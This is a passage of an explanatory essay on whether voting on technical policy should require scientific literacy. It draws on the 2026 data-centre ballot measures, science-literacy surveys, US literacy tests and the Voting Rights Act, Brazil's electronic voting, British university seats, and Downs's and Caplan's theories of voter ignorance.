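# Should voters have to understand the science? Scientific literacy, voter competence and votes on technical policy

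## The question, the main positions and what scientific literacy means

Democratic countries often vote on matters that depend partly on science, such as whether to build nuclear reactors, add fluoride to drinking water or tax carbon emissions. Citizens decide some of these directly, in referendums, and the rest through elected representatives. These are technical policy questions, meaning public decisions whose consequences depend on scientific or engineering facts that most citizens have not studied. Scientific literacy is knowledge of basic scientific facts and of how scientists produce and judge evidence. Surveys have found for decades that many adults have only modest scientific literacy, and this finding has helped sustain an old proposal that people should have to show some understanding of a subject before they get a say in it.

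How drastic the proposal is depends on its scope. A requirement for all elections would stop a citizen who failed a science test from voting for a president or a mayor. A requirement for a single referendum, such as one on a nuclear plant, would exclude that citizen from that vote only. A country could also let everyone vote on the goal and require knowledge only from the people who settle the technical part, such as how strong a reactor's containment must be. As the scope narrows, the test comes closer to covering the knowledge the decision requires. At its narrowest, though, the requirement hardly affects voters and amounts to a rule about which experts to appoint.

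A scientific literacy requirement is meant to secure voter competence, the ability to choose the option that serves the relevant goals, given the evidence available. Literacy doesn't guarantee competence, since a physicist may misjudge a farm bill. Nor is it always necessary. A farmer who knows no physics may vote well on a reactor by following the recommendation of an organisation with a good record on the subject. Political scientists call such a cue an information shortcut, because it lets an uninformed voter choose as an informed one would. Supporters of a requirement therefore have to show that literacy improves voters' choices and that the improvement is large enough to justify unequal political rights.

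### Facts and values in the data-centre votes

On 3 November 2026 voters in ten US states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, buildings full of servers that store and process data. The side that favoured limits won 40 of them, according to Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026). Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They defeated 13 that would have supported development. The side favouring limits lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. Nine of the 41 measures were only advisory.

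Some of the questions these voters faced were factual. The clearest example is whether data centres raise electricity bills. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 77% of respondents worried that data centres would raise their rates. Whether a household's bill goes up depends on spare generating capacity, the cost of new power lines and how regulators divide that cost among customers. A utility economist can estimate the effect, and a voter's guess can be wrong. Water quality is also a factual matter. After Meta began building a data centre in Louisiana, residents complained of brown tap water, according to OPB's *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (2026). A hydrologist could test whether the construction caused it.

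Other parts of the choice required no scientific knowledge. OPB reported that residents also objected to secrecy in the deals between developers and local governments. Matthew Crowe, who had just unseated the mayor of Menomonie, Wisconsin, said in a story carried by Urban Milwaukee that liberal voters worried about the environmental footprint, while conservative voters did not want to lose farmland and rural culture. Two neighbours can agree on every number, including the megawatts, jobs and tax receipts, and still vote differently because only one of them would give up the field for the revenue.

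Some ballots mixed the two kinds of question in a single sentence. In Grove City, Ohio, Bonatesta reports, a development now needs voter approval if it covers over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts of power or uses over half a million gallons of water daily. The acreage limit is mostly about what residents want the town to look like, while whether 20 megawatts would strain the local grid is an engineering question. Janesville, Wisconsin, requires a vote on any project costing more than $450 million at one former industrial site. The proposal before the city council in March was for an 800-megawatt campus at an estimated $8 billion, according to Ballotpedia News, so it was clearly over the threshold even without a precise estimate.

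Science could therefore help estimate the harms that many people feared, but it could do little to settle how much harm to accept for how much revenue, or who should decide. It is harder to know how much each of these questions mattered to voters. The Reuters/Ipsos figures measure people's worries, which may not match the real effects of data centres, and the poll was not a survey of the people who voted in these 41 contests.

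The line between fact and value is also less clear than the example suggests. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must first decide how much evidence is enough, and that the answer depends on how bad a mistake would be. A hydrologist who tells a town that its wells are safe has made such a decision. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can avoid this decision by reporting probabilities and leaving others to act on them. That helps in principle, but a town council still has to know how to use the probabilities.

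### How surveys measure scientific literacy

The standard test in the United States has nine questions. The National Science Board's *Correct answers to trend questions about basic scientific facts, by respondent characteristic* (2020) lists them with their results since 1992. Seven are statements to mark true or false. The true ones are that the centre of the Earth is very hot, that the continents move, that electrons are smaller than atoms and that the father's gene decides a baby's sex. The false ones are that all radioactivity is man-made, that lasers focus sound waves and that antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria. The other two questions ask whether the Earth goes around the Sun or the Sun around the Earth and, for those who get that right, how long the orbit takes.

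US adults averaged 59% on the quiz in 1992, 65% in 2014 and 62% in 2018. These scores are less impressive than they look, because each of the nine questions offers only two or three answers and someone who guessed every time would expect to score about 46%. Adults without a high-school diploma averaged 41% in 2018, which is below the guessing score because "don't know" counts as a wrong answer. People with graduate degrees averaged 81%. The richest quarter of households scored 72% and the poorest 55%; men scored 65% and women 59%. A pass mark on this quiz would probably exclude poorer and less educated citizens at a higher rate than others. This is the basis of the demographic objection to knowledge filters, which is that they leave some social groups under-represented in the electorate and that this may bias its decisions.

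Other quizzes have produced similar results. In a Pew Research Center survey of January 2019, which the Genetic Literacy Project's *Pew survey* (2019) summarises, Americans averaged 6.7 correct answers out of 11, and 39% got at least nine. The European Commission's *European citizens' knowledge and attitudes towards science and technology* (2025) reports that in a ten-item quiz in autumn 2024, 10% of respondents across the European Union got more than eight items right and 26% got fewer than five. Results varied widely by country, with 81% of Swedes but 23% of Greeks knowing that antibiotics do not kill viruses. One item also shows how hard it is to write a fair test. The Commission's key marks as true the statement that the oxygen we breathe comes from plants, but a marine biologist might object that plankton, much of it algae and bacteria, produces roughly half of the world's oxygen.

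A wrong answer can also mean that the respondent knows the science and rejects it. Science News Explores' *U.S. grasp of science is improving* describes an experiment in which about three-quarters of Americans agreed that elephants evolved from earlier species, but only half of a separate group agreed that humans did. For this reason, the National Science Board has left human evolution and the big bang out of its score since 2010, according to NCSE, a US group that defends the teaching of evolution. Such rejection seems rare on less charged subjects. *Quasi-universal acceptance of basic science in the United States* (2025) reports that 782 Americans, when told the scientific answers to basic questions, accepted them 95.1% of the time. This suggests that most wrong answers on the usual quiz reflect things people never learned or have forgotten.

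Scientific literacy also includes understanding how science is done, and surveys show weaker results on this than on facts. The National Science Foundation's *Public trust in science remains high, but engagement is low* reports that 60% of US adults understood why a study might use a control group (people who do not get the treatment, for comparison) and that 50% could identify a scientific hypothesis. Newer definitions are broader. Howell and Brossard, in *What It Means to Be a Science-Literate Citizen in a Digital World*, divide literacy into understanding how scientists produce information, how media repackage it and how individuals interpret it. Mede, Howell and colleagues, in *Measuring Science Literacy in a Digital World*, turned this scheme into a 14-item scale and tested it in Switzerland and the United States in four languages. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific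 literacy on trust and belief*, a 2025 experiment, still measured literacy with eight factual questions of the kind asked about antibiotics and electrons.

None of the nine standard questions would have helped a voter in Grove City. They do not cover electricity grids or groundwater, or test whether people can compare a small risk with a large benefit. They also do not test the skill non-experts probably use most, working out whom to believe. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo, in WAMC's *We May Not Need An Electorate Of Scientists*, describes a study by Rainer Bromme and Eva Thomm in which 98 undergraduates read texts on climate change or physics and rated which kinds of expert were relevant to each. Most said they knew very little about the topics, yet their ratings correlated strongly with a benchmark the researchers built from citation records. Lombrozo cautions that university students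 are not a typical electorate, and that in a real controversy each side brings experts from the right field, so voters still have to decide which of them to trust.

### Four positions and their ancestry

The debate goes back to Plato, who in the *Republic* compared democracy to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none of them has learned navigation. Its modern form dates from the 1920s, when the American journalist Walter Lippmann argued in *Public Opinion* (1922) that citizens respond to simplified pictures of a world too large for them to observe. He wanted bureaus of experts to supply officials with reliable facts. In *The Phantom Public* (1925) he reduced the public's job to backing or opposing the people in charge when something has plainly gone wrong. The philosopher John Dewey accepted much of this diagnosis, but replied in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that the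 wearer of a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. Experts who lose touch with ordinary people therefore lose sight of which problems need solving. Dewey asked only that citizens be able to judge what other people's research meant for their common concerns, and he looked to education and better public discussion to give them that ability. Lippmann had already argued that no school could prepare a citizen for every issue that would come up.

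Jason Brennan, of Georgetown University, is the best-known living philosopher who defends knowledge requirements for voters. *Against Democracy* (2016) rests on the claim that citizens have a right not to live under incompetent decisions. Brennan considers several devices, including an exam that citizens would have to pass before voting. A system that by law gives more political power to people it judges more knowledgeable is called an epistocracy. David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, coined the word but opposes the idea. He grants that some people know more but denies that this gives them legitimate authority over the rest. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, defends equal votes on different grounds, arguing that large and varied groups can make better decisions than a few experts. Her view is a version of epistemic democracy, which holds that democracy is justified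 at least partly because equal voting and open discussion tend to produce good decisions.

Writers who follow Lippmann favour expert delegation, which gives a decision, or its technical part, to a specialist body. Stephen Breyer, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, proposed in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) that a small corps of expert officials set priorities among health and environmental risks. Everyone keeps an equal vote under such a scheme, and elected legislators can abolish the body if they dislike its work. The usual worry, which follows Rudner, is that experts would make the value judgements as well as the technical ones.

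A citizens' panel is meant to get informed judgement from ordinary people. Organisers select a group at random, and the members study the question, hear from experts, and then report or decide. James Fishkin, of Stanford University, has promoted a form of this since the late 1980s, and in her later work Landemore proposes giving such groups a central place in lawmaking. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that everyone not on the panel learns nothing and has to defer to it much as they would to experts.

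### What the public thinks

The Pew Research Center put a version of the dispute to 2,002 US adults by telephone in August 2014. In Pew Research Center's *Americans, Politics and Science Issues*, published in 2015, 60% said that public opinion should play an important role in policy decisions about scientific issues. Another 35% said it should not, because the issues are "too complex for the average person to understand". People with postgraduate degrees were among the likeliest to choose the second answer, and people without a college degree among the likeliest to choose the first. Pew has repeated the question four times, with the results that Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W158* (2024) sets out:

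| Survey | Important role for public opinion | Issues too complex |
|---|---|---|
| August 2014 (telephone) | 60% | 35% |
| January 2019 | 54% | 44% |
| April–May 2020 | 43% | 55% |
| September 2022 | 49% | 49% |
| October 2024 | 48% | 51% |

Part of the fall between 2014 and 2019 may come from the move to a mainly online panel. That move does not explain the 2020 drop, which coincided with the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when 87% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists. By October 2024 confidence had slipped to 76%, yet the share who thought the issues too complex was still about half. That year, according to Pew Research Center's *Public Trust in Scientists and Views on Their Role in Policymaking*, 55% of Republicans wanted an important role for public opinion, compared with 40% of Democrats. Despite the doubts about the public, only 43% of Americans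 thought that scientific experts usually make better policy decisions on scientific issues than other people do.

Europeans lean further towards expertise. In the European Commission's 2024 survey, 70% wanted decisions about science and technology to rest mainly on expert advice, and 28% preferred to follow what most people in the country think. When respondents had more choices, 52% wanted scientists, engineers and politicians to decide while keeping the public informed, 32% wanted officials to consult the public and take its opinion seriously, and only 8% wanted public opinion to be the main concern. These questions, like Pew's, are about how much weight public opinion as a whole should have. A respondent who thinks nuclear safety is too hard for the average person may want a regulator or a citizens' panel to handle it, but may still strongly oppose making voters pass a test at the polling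 station.

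## Literacy tests and extra votes for graduates: laws that tied voting to education

Governments have tried two ways of tying votes to education. Seven southern US states made citizens pass a reading test before they could register, and Britain gave university graduates a second vote. Neither country tested voters on science, but both policies lasted for generations, and economists and historians have learned a good deal about their effects.

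### How the southern tests worked

The Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution (1870) forbids states to deny anyone the vote because of race. Starting in 1890, Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana, Mississippi, North Carolina, South Carolina and Virginia evaded it with a rule that did not mention race, requiring people to be able to read and write before they could register. The U.S. Supreme Court's *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966) explains that this worked because more than two-thirds of Black adults in each of these states were illiterate in 1890, compared with less than a quarter of white adults. Before the Civil War, most slave states had made it a crime to teach Black people to read.

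A plain reading test would also have disenfranchised many poor whites, so the states added exemptions. Grandfather clauses let people register without a test if their ancestors had been able to vote. South Carolina excused anyone who had paid the taxes on property assessed at $300 or more. An "understanding" clause let illiterate people register if they could explain a passage of the constitution to an official's satisfaction. Senator Ben Tillman, who dominated South Carolina's constitutional convention of 1895, told the delegates that this clause involved no fraud and was "just simply showing partiality, perhaps", which drew laughter, according to the official journal.

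State legislatures wrote the requirements, but the local registrar, the official who kept the voting roll, ran the test and judged the answers. As more Black southerners learned to read, the states added tests of character, citizenship and interpretation, which gave registrars more discretion. *Valuing the Vote* (Cascio and Washington, 2012) reports that registrars asked Black applicants "Who was the Creator?" and "Are all people born alike?", and failed people for a misspelling or for not giving their age to the day. In Panola County, Mississippi, the registrar told Black applicants to interpret a provision on the interest rate of the Chickasaw School Fund. A white applicant in Louisiana passed an interpretation test by writing "FRDUM FOOF SPETGH". In Alabama, a registrar filled in the whole form for a white applicant who had never finished first grade.

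Education did little to protect Black applicants from rejection. The registrar of Forrest County, Mississippi, rejected six Black applicants with bachelor's degrees, three of whom also had master's degrees. Of the 33 Black citizens who complained to the federal Civil Rights Commission in Alabama in 1958, 26 had finished high school, including ten with college degrees, six of whom had doctorates. By 1964, only 19.4% of voting-age Black residents were registered in Alabama and 6.4% in Mississippi, and white registration was roughly 50 percentage points higher or more. The tests did not reliably produce a better-educated electorate, since they let in people who could barely write and kept out people with doctorates.

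### From Lassiter to the Voting Rights Act

At first the courts tried to separate honest tests from dishonest ones. In 1949, according to vLex's encyclopedia entry *Literacy Test*, the Supreme Court let stand a ruling against a requirement that voters "understand and explain" an article of the US Constitution, because the requirement gave the registrar so much discretion. In *Lassiter v. Northampton County Board of Elections* (1959), the Court upheld a simpler North Carolina rule that required every applicant to be able to read and write any section of the state constitution in English. Louise Lassiter, a Black resident, had challenged the law itself, and the justices unanimously held that a state could apply such a test to voters of all races.

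*Lassiter* is still a good statement of the case for a fair literacy test. Justice William O. Douglas granted that illiterate people may be intelligent voters, but thought a state could reasonably prefer voters able to follow a campaign in print. A supporter of scientific literacy requirements could make a similar argument about a referendum in which both sides cite studies of groundwater.

But challengers had to prove dishonesty county by county, and a single lawsuit could take 6,000 hours of searching registration records. In Dallas County, Alabama, four years of litigation raised the number of registered Black voters from 156 to 383, out of about 15,000 Black residents of voting age. After a federal appeals court ordered registrars in Forrest County to give Black applicants the same help that white applicants had received, the Mississippi legislature required everyone to complete the form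 without help or error. The new rule applied to both races, but most white residents had already registered under the old one.

Congress stopped relying on separate lawsuits when it passed the Voting Rights Act of 1965. The Act suspended tests in any state or county that had one in November 1964 and where fewer than half of voting-age residents had registered or voted. Its definition of a test includes any requirement to show "knowledge of any particular subject", which would cover a science exam. South Carolina sued, but in 1966 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Congress could suspend even fairly run tests. The Court reasoned that these states had let illiterate whites register for decades, so fair tests would preserve the results of earlier discrimination, and that making everyone register again would have been too harsh.

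Gaston County, North Carolina, then asked to reinstate its test. In 1969 the Court refused, reasoning that the county's segregated schools had given Black residents a worse education and that even an impartial test would therefore put them at a disadvantage in voting. Congress extended the ban to the whole country in 1970 and made it permanent in 1975. A US state that wanted to test its voters on science would first need Congress to change the law.

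### What changed when the tests ended

Black registration rose quickly and had passed 50% in every southern state by 1967, according to NBER's *Valuing the Vote* (2012), a summary of Cascio and Washington's research. To find out whether the new voters benefited, Cascio and Washington studied the money that state governments passed to local governments between 1957 and 1982. These transfers made up about 37% of local revenue in the South before the Act, and nearly three-quarters of the money was for education.

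Cascio and Washington made three comparisons, because a simple before-and-after comparison would also have captured the effects of the civil rights movement and school desegregation, which were changing the whole region at the same time. Within each state, they compared counties with larger Black shares of the population to counties with smaller ones. They then measured how that gap changed after 1965. Finally, they subtracted the change in the same gap in Arkansas, Florida, Tennessee and Texas, four southern states that also had a history of slavery and disenfranchisement but had no literacy test to abolish.

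In the former test states, each additional percentage point of Black population in a county was associated with 0.46% more growth in presidential turnout and 0.43% more growth in state funding per resident than in the comparison states. The average county in a test state was 29% Black, so ending the test raised its state funding by about 12.4% over twenty years. The figure is 16.4% in the later version of the study, according to Salon's *How the prison industrial complex is corrupting American elections* (2015).

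The funding data are limited because they come only every five years. Just two readings predate the Act, and in the year-by-year estimates the difference is statistically clear only in 1977. The result held when the economists limited the sample to counties with similar Black population shares and when they allowed for desegregation and political activism. It also fits how politicians behaved. None of these states had a Black governor during the period, so white politicians had to be responding to Black voters. George Wallace of Alabama promised "segregation forever" at his inauguration in 1963, but in 1971 he told the state that it belonged to Black and white people alike.

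Cascio and Washington added each county's high-school completion rate to their estimates to check whether the tests had been keeping out the uneducated. The results barely changed, which supports the view that the tests had selected voters by race. The study is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a test does select for knowledge, though it is strong evidence that politicians neglect people who cannot vote.

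### Brazil's voting machines

Brazil is a better case, because the obstacle there was literacy itself and nobody had designed it to keep anyone out. Until the late 1990s, Brazilians voted for state legislators by writing a candidate's name or five-digit number on a paper ballot with only written instructions. In 1998, voters in the state of São Paulo chose among 1,265 candidates for the legislature. Almost a quarter of Brazilian adults could not read or write a simple note, and officials threw out a large share of the ballots because they were blank or contained errors.

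The election authority then introduced an electronic voting machine, mainly to speed up the count. Voters typed the candidate's number on a keypad like a telephone's, and the machine displayed the candidate's photograph for them to confirm. If the number was wrong, it showed an error message. The authority did not have enough machines for everyone in the 1998 election, so it sent them only to municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters.

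*Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (Fujiwara 2015) used this cut-off as a natural experiment. A town with 40,000 registered voters is much like a town with 41,000, and towns could not have arranged to be on one side of the cut-off because officials had counted the voters two years before announcing it. Any sudden difference between the two groups in 1998 should therefore come from the machines. The share of votes that counted jumped from about 78% just below the cut-off to about 90% just above it. There was no such jump in 1994, when everyone used paper, or in 2002, when everyone used machines. Turnout did not change either. The gain was about 15 percentage points in municipalities with high illiteracy and 9 points in the others, which suggests that most of the additional valid votes came from less-educated people.

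To see whether this affected policy, Fujiwara compared states rather than towns, because states control much of Brazil's health spending. States where most voters lived in large municipalities got most of their machines in 1998, and the other states got most of theirs in 2002. If the machines mattered, health spending should have risen faster in the first group after 1998 and in the second group after 2002, and it did. Fujiwara estimates that giving an effective vote to about a tenth of the electorate raised state health spending by 34% over eight years. Among mothers who had not completed primary school, the share with more than seven prenatal visits rose by 7 percentage points and the share of babies born under 2,500 grams fell by half a percentage point, from an average of 7.7%, with no such change among better-educated mothers.

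The evidence from the towns is very strong. The evidence from the states is weaker, because Brazil has only 27 of them, counting the federal district, and the estimate holds only if nothing else followed the same unusual timetable. A later article, *Free or fair elections* (2020), reports that bringing in poorer voters does not necessarily raise public spending. It also reports that voter rolls grew faster in municipalities with machines, a possible sign of people voting more than once. But Fujiwara found no jump in registration at the cut-off, and multiple voting would be an odd explanation for prenatal care improving only among the least-educated mothers.

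### Mill's extra votes and the university seats

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the English philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill argued that it was unjust to leave anyone without a voice, but saw no reason why every voice should be equal. When two people share an interest and disagree about it, one has to give way, and Mill thought it odd that it should be the one with the better judgement. He reasoned that people can decide private matters alone, but government is everyone's joint business. He concluded that educated people should have two or more votes, and that nobody would reasonably feel insulted by this as long as they kept a vote of their own.

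Mill admitted that there was no way to tell which of two individuals was the better judge, so he proposed to assign extra votes by group. Graduates and members of the learned professions would get them, as would employers, bankers and foremen, because he believed their work required more thought than a labourer's. He rejected wealth as a qualification, calling it "supremely odious". He also insisted that even the poorest citizen be able to earn the extra votes by passing a voluntary examination, and that the educated never have enough votes to outvote everyone else and pass laws in their own interest. Still, assuming that a banker is wiser than a carpenter comes close to rewarding the wealth that Mill wanted to exclude.

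Britain already had something similar on a small scale. James I gave Oxford and Cambridge two seats each in Parliament in 1603, and graduates voted for these members as well as in the constituency where they lived. The Reform Act of 1867, which gave the vote to most urban working men, also created a seat for the University of London. *Voices and votes* (Parry, 2018) describes this as a small counterweight to democracy. The university's first member, Robert Lowe, was famous for opposing votes for working men and could hardly have won an ordinary large constituency.

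By 1936 there were twelve university members in a House of Commons of 615. When a Labour member moved to abolish their seats that February, the debate in Hansard (1936), the official record of Parliament, centred on who the graduates were. The twelve seats had 164,692 electors in total, fewer than the 167,939 in Romford, which had one member. The mover read from an old book by Ramsay MacDonald, the former Labour prime minister, which argued that educational tests pick out a class able to pay high fees. By then MacDonald had lost an ordinary seat and returned to Parliament as a member for the Scottish universities. A Cambridge member replied that half of its undergraduates now had scholarships or other aid, and that education was a better ground for a second vote than business premises, which also carried one.

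MPs for university seats did not always speak for their own class. Eleanor Rathbone, who sat for the combined English universities from 1929, campaigned for family allowances, according to Wonkhe's *The history of university representation*. The Labour government abolished the seats anyway. Hansard (1948) records that the home secretary, James Chuter Ede, promised every adult citizen "a vote, and only one vote" when he introduced the bill. *When graduates voted twice* (Lyons, 2020) reports that Ede also quoted the Liberal politician Herbert Samuel as saying that "a high education is no guarantee of political wisdom".

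The twelve members elected by graduates were too few to show whether educated voters make better policy, and the graduate vote was not designed for technical questions. A classics graduate had the same second vote as a chemist, and the members they elected voted on laws about church property as well as poisons.

### Would an honest science test do better?

Defenders of knowledge requirements can reasonably reply that southern registrars cheated in administering the tests, and that a state can correct this without giving up testing. Governments test drivers and doctors on relevant knowledge. A written exam of the kind Jason Brennan proposes could use the same published questions for everyone, and a machine could mark it without any information about race.

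Elsewhere in the chapter, Mill supports a minimal test in which applicants copy an English sentence and do a sum in front of the registrar. Mill would have liked voters also to know some history and "the conformation of the earth", the closest the proposal comes to a science requirement. But Mill saw no trustworthy way to examine people in such subjects, and thought that trying would lead to "partiality, chicanery, and every kind of fraud". It was better, Mill thought, to give or refuse the vote to everyone than to let an official choose. This was a fair prediction of what southern registrars later did, but standardised printed exams have since removed much of the problem.

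The problem of who writes the questions remains. Literacy tests outside the South were mostly aimed at immigrants, and Cascio and Washington note that officials ran them more fairly than in the South and that they excluded far fewer people. But New York's test was in English, so even when registrars applied it honestly, it excluded many Puerto Rican citizens who had been to school and could read Spanish. Whoever writes a nuclear-power exam would face a similar choice, since different people would pass a test on reactor physics and a test on construction costs. A governing party would have reason to prefer the version that favored its own supporters, and all such rules carry this risk of political capture.

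Mill's other reason for holding back was that not everyone could get the necessary schooling. Gaston County lost for the same reason, and honest marking would not fix unequal access to schooling. Adults with little schooling score far lower than graduates on the standard US science quiz, and even a fair exam would reproduce that gap in the electorate, which is the demographic objection.

Brazil is most useful for judging whether the people who failed would then suffer for it. The paper ballot involved no racist registrar and worked as a literacy test by accident. Fujiwara estimates that state governments spent less on the health care that poor mothers relied on while it was in use. The voters whose ballots counted were better educated on average and may have understood medicine better too, but many of them used private doctors and had less reason to care about public clinics. So the reply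 about bad administration works well for much of what happened in Alabama, but not for Brazil.

How far the Brazilian result applies to a science test depends on the test's scope. The paper ballot weakened poor people's influence over the whole state legislature, but a citizen who failed an exam for a single referendum on a reactor would still vote for the legislature, so politicians would still have to court them. Mill's extra votes would also leave everyone some influence, so the evidence on neglect counts less against them than against exclusion. The danger of neglect is greatest when a decision mainly burdens people with less schooling. For example, a carbon tax without a rebate takes a larger share of a poor household's income, and voters who had passed a climate exam might understand warming very well but still give too little weight to poor households' heating bills.

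## Why voters stay uninformed: rational ignorance and the survey of economists and the public

Surgeons and lawyers vote on reactors and power lines that they have never studied, so poor schooling cannot be the only reason why voters know little about technical questions. In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957), the American economist Anthony Downs argued that most citizens, educated or not, would be wasting their time if they studied politics in order to vote better. Economists call this rational ignorance, which means remaining uninformed because the effort of learning outweighs the likely benefit of one vote. If Downs was right, urging voters to learn more will achieve little.

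### Downs's calculation

By "rational" Downs meant efficient. A rational person does something only if the return is greater than the cost. Learning takes time even when the information is free, and Downs counted only the time people spend on purpose, leaving out what they pick up from the car radio or a newspaper at the barber's. The return is the benefit of voting for the right side instead of the wrong one. But a voter gets that benefit only by deciding the result, because otherwise the same side wins anyway. So:

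expected gain = (chance of casting the deciding vote × value of the better outcome) − cost of learning

Suppose a country of 15 million people holds a referendum on building nuclear reactors, and 10 million of them vote. The right decision is worth $2,000 to each resident over the coming decades, but finding out which decision is right takes about 20 hours of reading. At $20 an hour, that time is worth $400. Polls point to an even split, with a typical error of four percentage points, so the chance of an exact tie among the other voters is about one in a million. One millionth of $2,000 is a fifth of a cent. Someone who did no reading would still pick the right side half the time, so if reading raises the chance of being right to 80%, it gains the voter 0.06 cents.

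This assumes that voters care only about themselves. The right decision is worth $30 billion to the country as a whole, and a voter who gives other people's gains even a little weight gets a very different answer:

| Value the voter puts on $1 for another resident | Expected gain from reading | Gain after the $400 cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.0006 | −$400 |
| 1 cent | $90 | −$310 |
| 5 cents | $450 | $50 |
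| $1 | $9,000 | $8,600 |

The size of the country hardly matters to an unselfish voter, because doubling the electorate halves the chance of a tie but doubles the number of people who benefit. Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan used this reasoning in 2007 to argue that voting can be rational for people who care about others. The argument depends on the race being fairly close. If the polls were 60 to 40, the chance of a tie would be about one in 23 million, and even a voter who valued everyone equally would expect to gain about $395, slightly less than the cost of the reading.

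Gelman, Nate Silver and Edlin allowed for errors in the forecasts and put the average American's chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election at about one in 60 million. Some writers think the chance of deciding an election is far smaller. Tulenheimo and Ronzitti (2024), in *Democracy and Knowledge*, repeat the economist Steven Landsburg's calculation that an American was likelier to win the Powerball jackpot several times in a row than to decide the 2004 presidential election. Odds that long come from assuming that one knows almost exactly how the electorate leans.

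Jason Brennan accepts that most voters want to promote the common good. If so, self-interest alone can't explain why they know so little. They may care about strangers but value a stranger's dollar at less than five cents of their own, or they may think they already know enough. Or perhaps hardly anyone calculates whether becoming informed is worth the effort.

Downs saw that everyone would be better off if most voters were well informed. But people benefit from better policies whether or not they did any of the reading, so each has a reason to leave it to others. Downs observed that the usual solution to such a problem is for everyone to agree to be coerced, as taxpayers do. A scientific literacy requirement would be weak coercion, because its only penalty would be the loss of a vote, which by this calculation is worth a fraction of a cent to its owner. Someone who won't read for 20 hours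 to vote well is unlikely to do it just to be allowed to vote. Most of those who passed would probably be people who already knew the subject or cared a great deal about voting.

Downs accepted that some people have good reason to be informed, for example because they enjoy politics, expect a very close result, or want to persuade other voters or lobby the government. An electricity company with a billion dollars at stake in a reactor referendum will pay engineers to study it, and can then publicise only the facts that favour its side. Downs therefore thought that equal votes do not give people equal influence when information takes time or money to get. The economist Mancur Olson, who also linked rational ignorance to the power of organised groups, called this ignorance a "sad and inescapable reality" in *How Bright are the Northern Lights*.

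### Does the theory fit how people behave?

If people stay uninformed because they gain too little from learning, paying them for correct answers should improve their scores. Markus Prior and Arthur Lupia tested this in *Money, Time, and Political Knowledge* (2008), an experiment with more than 1,200 Americans. Some respondents earned a dollar for each correct answer to a political quiz, some had a day to answer instead of a minute, and some had both. These changes raised the number of correct answers by 11% to 24%, so ordinary surveys understate what people know or could easily find out. But in the reactor example, the selfish gain from reading was less than a thousandth of a dollar, and here a full dollar per answer produced only a modest improvement. This is partly because a payment during an interview comes too late to make up for years of not following politics.

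A referendum might also give people a reason to learn, even though it barely raises the chance that a single vote will count. Campaigners have to explain the issue, and people argue about it at work, where having no opinion is embarrassing. Benz and Stutzer (2002), in *Are Voters Better Informed When They Have a Larger Say in Politics*, looked for this effect in a 1996 survey that asked about 65,000 people in 15 countries ten questions about the European Union. People in the six countries that had held referendums on EU matters got an average of 3.82 right, compared with 3.21 in the other nine. The difference was no longer statistically significant after they allowed for education, income and other characteristics. Luxembourg, which had held no referendum, had the highest score. People in Austria, Denmark, Finland and Sweden, which had voted in 1993 or 1994, knew more than similar people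 elsewhere, but people in France and Ireland, which had voted in 1992, did not. This suggests that people learn something from a campaign but soon forget it.

Switzerland allows a finer comparison, because some of its 26 cantons make it much easier than others for citizens to force a vote on a law. Benz and Stutzer measured political knowledge with three questions about national politics from a survey taken after the 1995 election. Going from Geneva's rights, the weakest, to Basel-Landschaft's, the strongest, raised the chance of scoring a point higher by 7.5 percentage points, about as much as belonging to a political party. But French-speaking and Italian-speaking cantons have weaker rights on average, and people there also follow national politics less, so allowing for language halved the effect. In a smaller survey in 2000, the effect vanished. Benz and Stutzer attribute this to an unusually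 popular president, whom 84% of respondents could name, and they may be right, but an effect that depends on who is president is weak evidence.

The theory better explains who votes. Hodler, Luechinger and Stutzer (2012), in *The Effects of Voting Costs on the Democratic Process and Public Finances*, found that where Swiss cantons made voting easier by allowing postal ballots, turnout was higher and voters knew less about the issues. This is what one would expect if the least interested citizens stay at home until voting becomes easy.

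But the same theory has trouble explaining why anyone votes. Half an hour at a polling station costs $10 at the rate in the example, thousands of times what a selfish voter stands to gain, yet millions of people go. Later theorists added a sense of civic duty to the calculation, as Vasić notes in *Compulsory Voting*. That accounts for turnout, but we might expect people who vote out of duty to read about the issues out of duty too. One possible reason they don't is that neighbours can see who votes but not who has read about the issues. Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer found evidence for part of this in a 2008 study of a primary election in Michigan. Turnout was 37.8% among people who received a letter promising to show their neighbours whether they had voted, compared with 29.7% among people who received nothing.

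Rational ignorance also doesn't explain why people who have studied a subject very little are often sure about it. If they were merely uninformed, we would expect them to say they don't know or to guess, and random guesses would largely average out in a big electorate. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, argues that voters' mistakes don't average out, because most of them lean the same way.

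### What economists and the public believed in 1996

Caplan's evidence in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) comes from a 1996 survey by the *Washington Post*, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard University. Interviewers put the same questions to 1,510 randomly chosen American adults and 250 economists with doctorates. In one series, respondents rated possible causes of economic trouble as a major reason, a minor reason or no reason why the economy was not doing better. Most of the public called high spending on foreign aid a major reason. Few economists agreed, and foreign aid was only about 1% of the federal budget.

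Caplan compared the public's answers with economists' on 37 questions and sorted the differences into four biases. Antimarket bias is a tendency to underestimate how well markets work. When petrol prices rose, for example, most of the public blamed oil companies' pursuit of profit, while most economists pointed to supply and demand. Antiforeign bias is a tendency to underestimate the benefits of dealing with foreigners through trade or immigration. Make-work bias is a tendency to judge an economy by how many jobs it has rather than how much it produces, which would explain why the public worried much more than economists about companies cutting staff. Pessimistic bias is a belief that the economy is in worse shape than it is.

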